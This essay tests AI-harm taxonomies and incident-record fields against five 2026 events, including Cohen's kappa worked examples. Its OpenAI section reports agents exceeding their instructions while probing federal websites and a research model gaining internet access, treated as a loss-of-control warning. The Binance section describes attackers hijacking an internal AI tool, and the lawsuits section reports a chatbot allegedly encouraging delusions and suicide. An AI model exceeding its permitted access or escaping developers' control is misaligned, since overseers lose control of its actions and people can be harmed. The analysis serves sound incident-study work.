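On or about 29 October, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, in a statement that Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) quotes. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's investigation, which traced the attack to June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to open a "coding assignment" that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' devices. Nine days later they used stolen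 credentials to steal the money.

Between 11 and 17 November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The FAA failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) gives the official explanations as server bugs at Microsoft, overloaded old equipment at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan and a botched update at Apple. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage.

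The NSA's failure is the only one that an official has linked to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites depend on. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on patching those flaws, after which some systems didn't come back up. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

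OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives the internet access as the reason for the pause, though someone who read only AsiaOne's headline would think it was the government websites.

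On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

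The last event unfolded much more slowly. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Graduate programmes lost 27% of their students over the same two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the drop. Press coverage links it to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

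### Where the taxonomies put them

The placements in this table follow each taxonomy's published definitions, though another reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Event | Critch and Russell's tree | MIT causes | MIT domains | EU's four risks | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | Bigger than expected, or state weaponisation | Human, intentional, after deployment | Misuse, or privacy and security | Cyber offence, doubtfully | Cyberattacks |
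| November outages | Diffusion of responsibility, or none | Human, unintentional, after deployment (NSA only) | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's pause | None | AI, intent unclear, before deployment | AI system safety | Loss of control | Loss of control, as a warning only |
| Suits against OpenAI | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | AI or human, intent disputed, after deployment | Human-computer interaction, misinformation or toxicity | None | Unreliable systems, or loss of autonomy |
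| Fall in enrolment | Diffusion of responsibility | Other, unintentional, after deployment | Socioeconomic harm | None | Labour market |

Only eight of the 25 placements are clear. Six events-and-taxonomy pairs have no box at all, and the remaining 11 are split or doubtful.

The Binance theft could go in either of two places in Critch and Russell's tree, depending on who counts as a creator of the AI system. The people who built Binance's tool presumably expected it to help some engineers and have little effect on society, which makes the theft "bigger than expected". That label gives no indication that a hostile government might be involved. If the hackers count as creators because they gave the tool a new purpose, the theft falls under state weaponisation. It may not belong in the tree at all, since the tree covers only harm to a whole society and Binance says it will bear the loss itself.

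The MIT domains separate misuse of AI from attacks on AI systems, but the Binance hackers did both when they hijacked the tool. The EU's cyber category covers models that make large attacks much easier, which AI probably didn't do here. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, says the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, didn't require a language model.

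The November outages fit the taxonomies poorly, partly because it isn't clear that they are one event. Taken together, they have many causes and no single culprit, which sounds like diffusion of responsibility. But someone is responsible for each outage, and only the NSA's has a reported connection to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes a useful distinction between risks from AI that succeeds at something people don't want and risks from AI that fails at something they do want. In the NSA's case, the software that found the PHP flaws fits neither category, because it succeeded at something useful and the trouble came when people acted on the result.

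A cluster of outages doesn't need a common cause either. Suppose major outages occur independently, at an average of two a week. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events bunch together, gives a 0.45% chance of seven or more in any one week, or about one such week every four years. The researcher Rohit Krishnan, whose analysis TechRadar cites, judged this probably the worst run of outages in 13 years. Such a run is unusual, but the true average rate could easily be low enough for it to happen by chance.

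OpenAI's pause has no place in Critch and Russell's tree because no large harm followed. It fits best in the EU's list, which directs developers to check, before releasing a model, for signs that it could escape their control. Under the international report's stricter definition of loss of control, the episode is at most a warning because OpenAI soon recovered. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, the model's action would count as intentional if the access was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the news reports don't establish that it was.

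In the lawsuits, the tree's label for the harm depends on the verdict. It is "worse than expected" if OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to pose a substantial risk, and "wilful indifference" if it did. Among the allegations, bad medical advice is misinformation, while encouraging a delusion might count as overreliance or toxic content. A chatbot misleading one vulnerable teenager is too small a case for the EU's manipulation category, but it could come under mental health, one of the code's wider examples.

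More of the taxonomies have a clear place for the fall in enrolment than for any other event, although the evidence that AI caused it is the weakest of the five. The fall may not even be a harm. A student who chooses nursing over a degree with poor job prospects could end up better off, but an exaggerated headline could also put someone off computing and lose them a good career. A taxonomy can make a case look settled just because the wording of a heading fits it.

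### The fields a useful record needs

Most of these problems come from asking one label to do too much. "Misuse" identifies a kind of actor and a motive, but leaves out the size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it. Separate fields allow a coder to record what is known and leave the rest blank. Three of the cases show what such records might contain:

| Field | Binance theft | NSA outage | Fall in enrolment |
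|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and intent | North Korean hackers, according to the FBI, to steal money | Staff trying to make systems safer | Many students, employers and AI companies, with no shared aim |
| Route | Fake interview, hijacked AI tool, stolen credentials | AI finds flaws, staff patch them, systems fail to restart | Fewer entry-level jobs, or fear that they will disappear |
| Who suffers | Binance | Users of an internal network | Universities, and perhaps students and employers |
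| Scale | More than $6.3 billion | One network | Over 12% fewer undergraduates in a year |
| Speed and reversibility | Months of preparation, part of the money frozen | Sudden, repairable | Gradual, slow to reverse |
| Evidence that AI was a cause | Documented for one step | Asserted by an official | Suspected |
| Warning signs | 57 other suspected attacks in 2026, a compromised computer in June | The PHP alert a month earlier | A fall the year before |
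| Responsible body | Binance, the FBI | NSA | None obvious |

The first field should have separate boxes for actor and intent, because people often know one without the other. The FBI could name a suspect in the Binance case within two days, but nobody can yet say what OpenAI expected of ChatGPT.

The route matters because the same label can cover quite different weaknesses. Binance's attackers turned the company's own AI tool against it, which Segal considers the new part of the attack. Most people who hear of an "AI attack" probably imagine hackers using a chatbot of their own. Tighter limits on what Binance's tool could reach might have closed the route the attackers used, but better detection of AI-written phishing emails wouldn't have.

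A record of the victims should distinguish the people first harmed from whoever ultimately bears the loss. The stolen assets were in customers' accounts, but Binance promised to cover the losses. The record should also give more than one figure for scale. If the theft came to $6.3 billion and Binance froze or intercepted $2.85 billion, about $3.45 billion was still missing.

Reversibility is easy to confuse with compensation. The Block reports that Binance replenished 98% of the affected assets. Financial Express had earlier described 95% of the stolen tokens as recovered, but its article also says the remainder would take longer to "source", which suggests that Binance was obtaining replacements. The customers got their money back, but the thieves kept much of what they stole. If a coder recorded the theft as 98% reversible, a regulator might think nearly all of the stolen assets had been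 recovered from the thieves.

The evidence field needs a date as well as a grade. On 30 October, the day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI's involvement. Four days later, The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported Binance's account of the hijacked tool. Both articles were reasonable when they appeared, but a database with a single permanent entry for AI involvement would have recorded the wrong answer or none.

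Four grades would probably be enough:

- suspected, when the timing or circumstances fit
- asserted, when someone in a position to know says so
- documented, when an investigation sets out how it happened
- confirmed, when an outsider has checked the evidence

These grades measure whether AI played a part, and coders should record separately whether it changed the outcome. Binance's attackers might have reached the other engineers' computers without the AI tool. For the NSA, coders would also have to consider what hackers could have done with the flaws if AI had never found them, since a failed repair may still do less harm than a break-in.

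The enrolment figures show why plausible explanations should stay at the lowest grade until somebody tests them. Graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on foreign students, so visa rules may account for some of their larger fall. A researcher could compare computing with other subjects that lead to well-paid jobs in which AI has replaced few beginners. If those subjects had also lost a tenth of their students, AI would be a poor explanation for most of the drop.

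A record of warning signs is most useful when it also shows how people responded to them. Binance had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many with similar methods, and had replaced the computer compromised in June, but it still missed the fake interview in September. Segal points out that employees may hesitate to report such an interview because they would have to admit to job-hunting on a work computer. Companies could encourage reporting by promising in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. A taxonomy without a field for warning signs would have no natural place to record that lesson.

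The responsible body is the organisation with the power to act, which may differ from whoever is to blame. Students are leaving computing, for example, but it would be odd to make them responsible for the shortage of junior programmers that could follow. An empty field, as in this case, shows a government that nobody has the job of dealing with the problem.

### Five tests, and how far coders agree

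Adding fields is cheap on paper, so a taxonomy should have to pass some tests:

| Test | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Find out how many real cases have no suitable category |
| Little overlap | Find out how many cases fit several categories that are meant to be alternatives |
| Agreement between coders | Have people classify the same cases separately |
| Public comprehension | Ask newcomers to explain the categories and apply them |
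| Use for action | Check whether different answers lead to different responses |

Some of these tests conflict. An "other" category makes coverage complete but doesn't help officials decide what to do. A case can also involve several harms, which is fine if the rules let coders record them all. Overlap is a problem when the categories are supposed to be mutually exclusive, or when someone adds up the totals as though they were.

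The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose Anna and Ben each sort 100 incidents into misuse and malfunction:

| | Ben: misuse | Ben: malfunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: misuse | 50 | 10 | 60 |
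| Anna: malfunction | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100. But if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would both have chosen misuse in 39% of cases (0.60 × 0.65) and both malfunction in 14% (0.40 × 0.35). Chance agreement is therefore 53%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb from the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.47 is "moderate", though they admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary.

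Kappa is especially useful for rare categories such as loss of control. Suppose two coders each find two such cases in 100 incidents but agree on only one. They agree on 98 of the 100 incidents, but 97 of those are cases both coders ruled out. They would agree about 96% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49. With so few cases, one changed answer would change kappa a lot, so a careful researcher would add more borderline examples to the test.

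A single agreement figure for a whole taxonomy can also hide where the coders disagree. If they agree on each of eight fields 90% of the time, independently of the other fields, they will agree on all eight in only 43% of cases (0.9⁸). Scoring only the combined label would make the scheme look unreliable, even though each field was fairly reliable. In the ChatGPT suits, coders would probably agree on the product and the alleged victims but disagree about what OpenAI knew. It is better to calculate kappa for each field and rewrite the definitions of the fields with low scores.

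There is no comparable figure for the MIT domains. Even high agreement would not show that the coding is accurate, because two coders can agree perfectly while following a misleading rule, such as recording every story that mentions AI as harm caused by AI.

It is easier to check whether the categories can guide action. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* links each of its categories to possible measures. It suggests checking customers' identities and better protecting models from theft for intentional harm, and investigating what went wrong for unintentional harm. If two answers in a field always lead to the same measure, the designers should consider merging them.

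### Sixty-six harms and seven kinds of victim

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, the most detailed recent proposal. It divides more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories and two broad domains. The domains are harm to individuals, such as injury or job loss, and harm to things outside the individual, such as companies, power grids, forests and elections.

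HARM66+ clearly covers the November outages because it lists failures of transport and communication whatever their cause. The enrolment case could go under educational disruption or employment. The Binance theft is harder to place, since it could count as fraud against a company, exposure to a cyberattack, a loss of assets or harm to the financial system. This casts doubt on the claim that the categories exclude each other. OpenAI's pause has no obvious category because nobody has identified a victim, and a list of harms is poorly suited to classifying near misses.

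Of the eight fields, HARM66+ best covers who is harmed. Khan and Prithula list seven kinds of victim: individuals, groups, institutions, other living things, natural environments, built systems, and abstract goods such as trust or democratic norms. They also consider how long a harm lasts and whether people can reverse it. But they treat the actor's identity mostly as a question of blame, and they have no separate fields for the route to harm, the evidence that AI was a cause, the warning signs, or the body that should respond.

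They do discuss "meta-harms", features of how harm develops, such as long delays, feedback loops and small harms that become serious when millions of people suffer them. These would improve the field for speed and scale. For example, a chatbot that makes each user slightly more isolated might never cause an incident worth reporting.

The evidence for the taxonomy is mixed. Khan and Prithula matched it to more than 1,500 recorded incidents and to harms in 16 works of science fiction, which suggests good coverage. They also checked whether removing any category would leave some harm without a proper description. That is a sensible test of whether each category is needed, but it doesn't show whether categories overlap. They don't describe any trial in which separate coders classified the same incidents.

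Their statistical test is much less informative than it looks. They judged how strongly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category and converted the answers into numbers. The figures in their table match a scale of 3 for direct concern, 2 for indirect, 1 for conditional and 0 for neutral. The test checks whether each category's average is above zero. No theory received a zero for any category, so every average was bound to be positive, and the tiny p-values add almost no information. The theories also aren't a random sample from any larger population.

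The reversibility ranking has problems too. It places infrastructure damage as less reversible than physical and medical harm, even though physical and medical harm includes death. The explanation is that a collapsing bridge may kill people, but those deaths should already count as physical harm. The durations and explanatory notes in the same table also appear to be misaligned with the categories. Psychological harm is marked short to medium, beside a note about company bailouts, while the note about trauma is on another row, marked medium to long. Anyone using the table to judge the ChatGPT suits could easily copy the wrong duration.

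Even a corrected ranking would be a poor substitute for looking at each case. Financial harm ranks as the most reversible, and the Binance customers got their assets back, but a pensioner who loses everything to a voice-cloning scam may not recover the money.

The long list works best as a set of reminders. Suppose a university plans to let AI grade essays and has checked the system for bias, data quality and security. Khan and Prithula suggest going through the other categories as well, which might raise questions about stress from unexplained marks or about whether employers will still trust the degree. Overlap between categories matters a lot when counting incidents, but it doesn't matter much here, because asking about the same problem twice takes little effort.

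### A short version for the public

A citizen who has just heard about the Binance theft would get more from a short explanation than from a list of 66 types of harm. It could say that hackers used a fake job interview to get into a company's computers, took over its AI tool and stole billions, and that the FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. It could add that an employer who asks you to run a program may be a warning sign, that you shouldn't run it on a work computer, and that you should tell your security team if you already have.

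That three-sentence version leaves out a lot, but it answers most of the six questions and includes something the reader can do. A short version would also help people report harms. A parent whose child has had disturbing conversations with a chatbot is unlikely to search a list of subdomains, but could describe what happened and who suffered. Trained coders could add the technical details later.

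A short version can turn uncertain cases into simple ones. During the November outages, social media filled with jokes and conspiracy theories. Senator Mark Warner called the disruptions a sign that AI was moving faster than people could manage, but also said there was good reason to see them as unintended results of making systems safer. A public heading of "AI failures" would have kept only his first point. Even the shortest version should therefore include the grade of evidence, perhaps as "AI's part: suspected".

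People may not fill in the detailed version, as happened with the risk sections of most model cards on Hugging Face. An investigator with eight fields to complete, several of them with subcategories, may also pick the first plausible answer. Only a few fields should be compulsory at the start. The rest can wait until somebody has investigated, provided the record shows which answers are still missing.

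The two versions need to share the same records, so that officials can update both at once when new evidence arrives, such as Binance's report of 3 November. If each technical code belongs to exactly one public heading, officials can add up the public totals without counting a case twice. Harm and cause would still need separate headings.

Before publishing the short version, its designers could show people 20 brief accounts of incidents and ask them to choose a heading for each. With four equally common headings, people who guessed would get about five right. The designers should also ask what people would do next and whom they would contact, because someone can choose the right heading and still not know how to respond. The 20 accounts should include the outages and a few incidents in which AI played no part.
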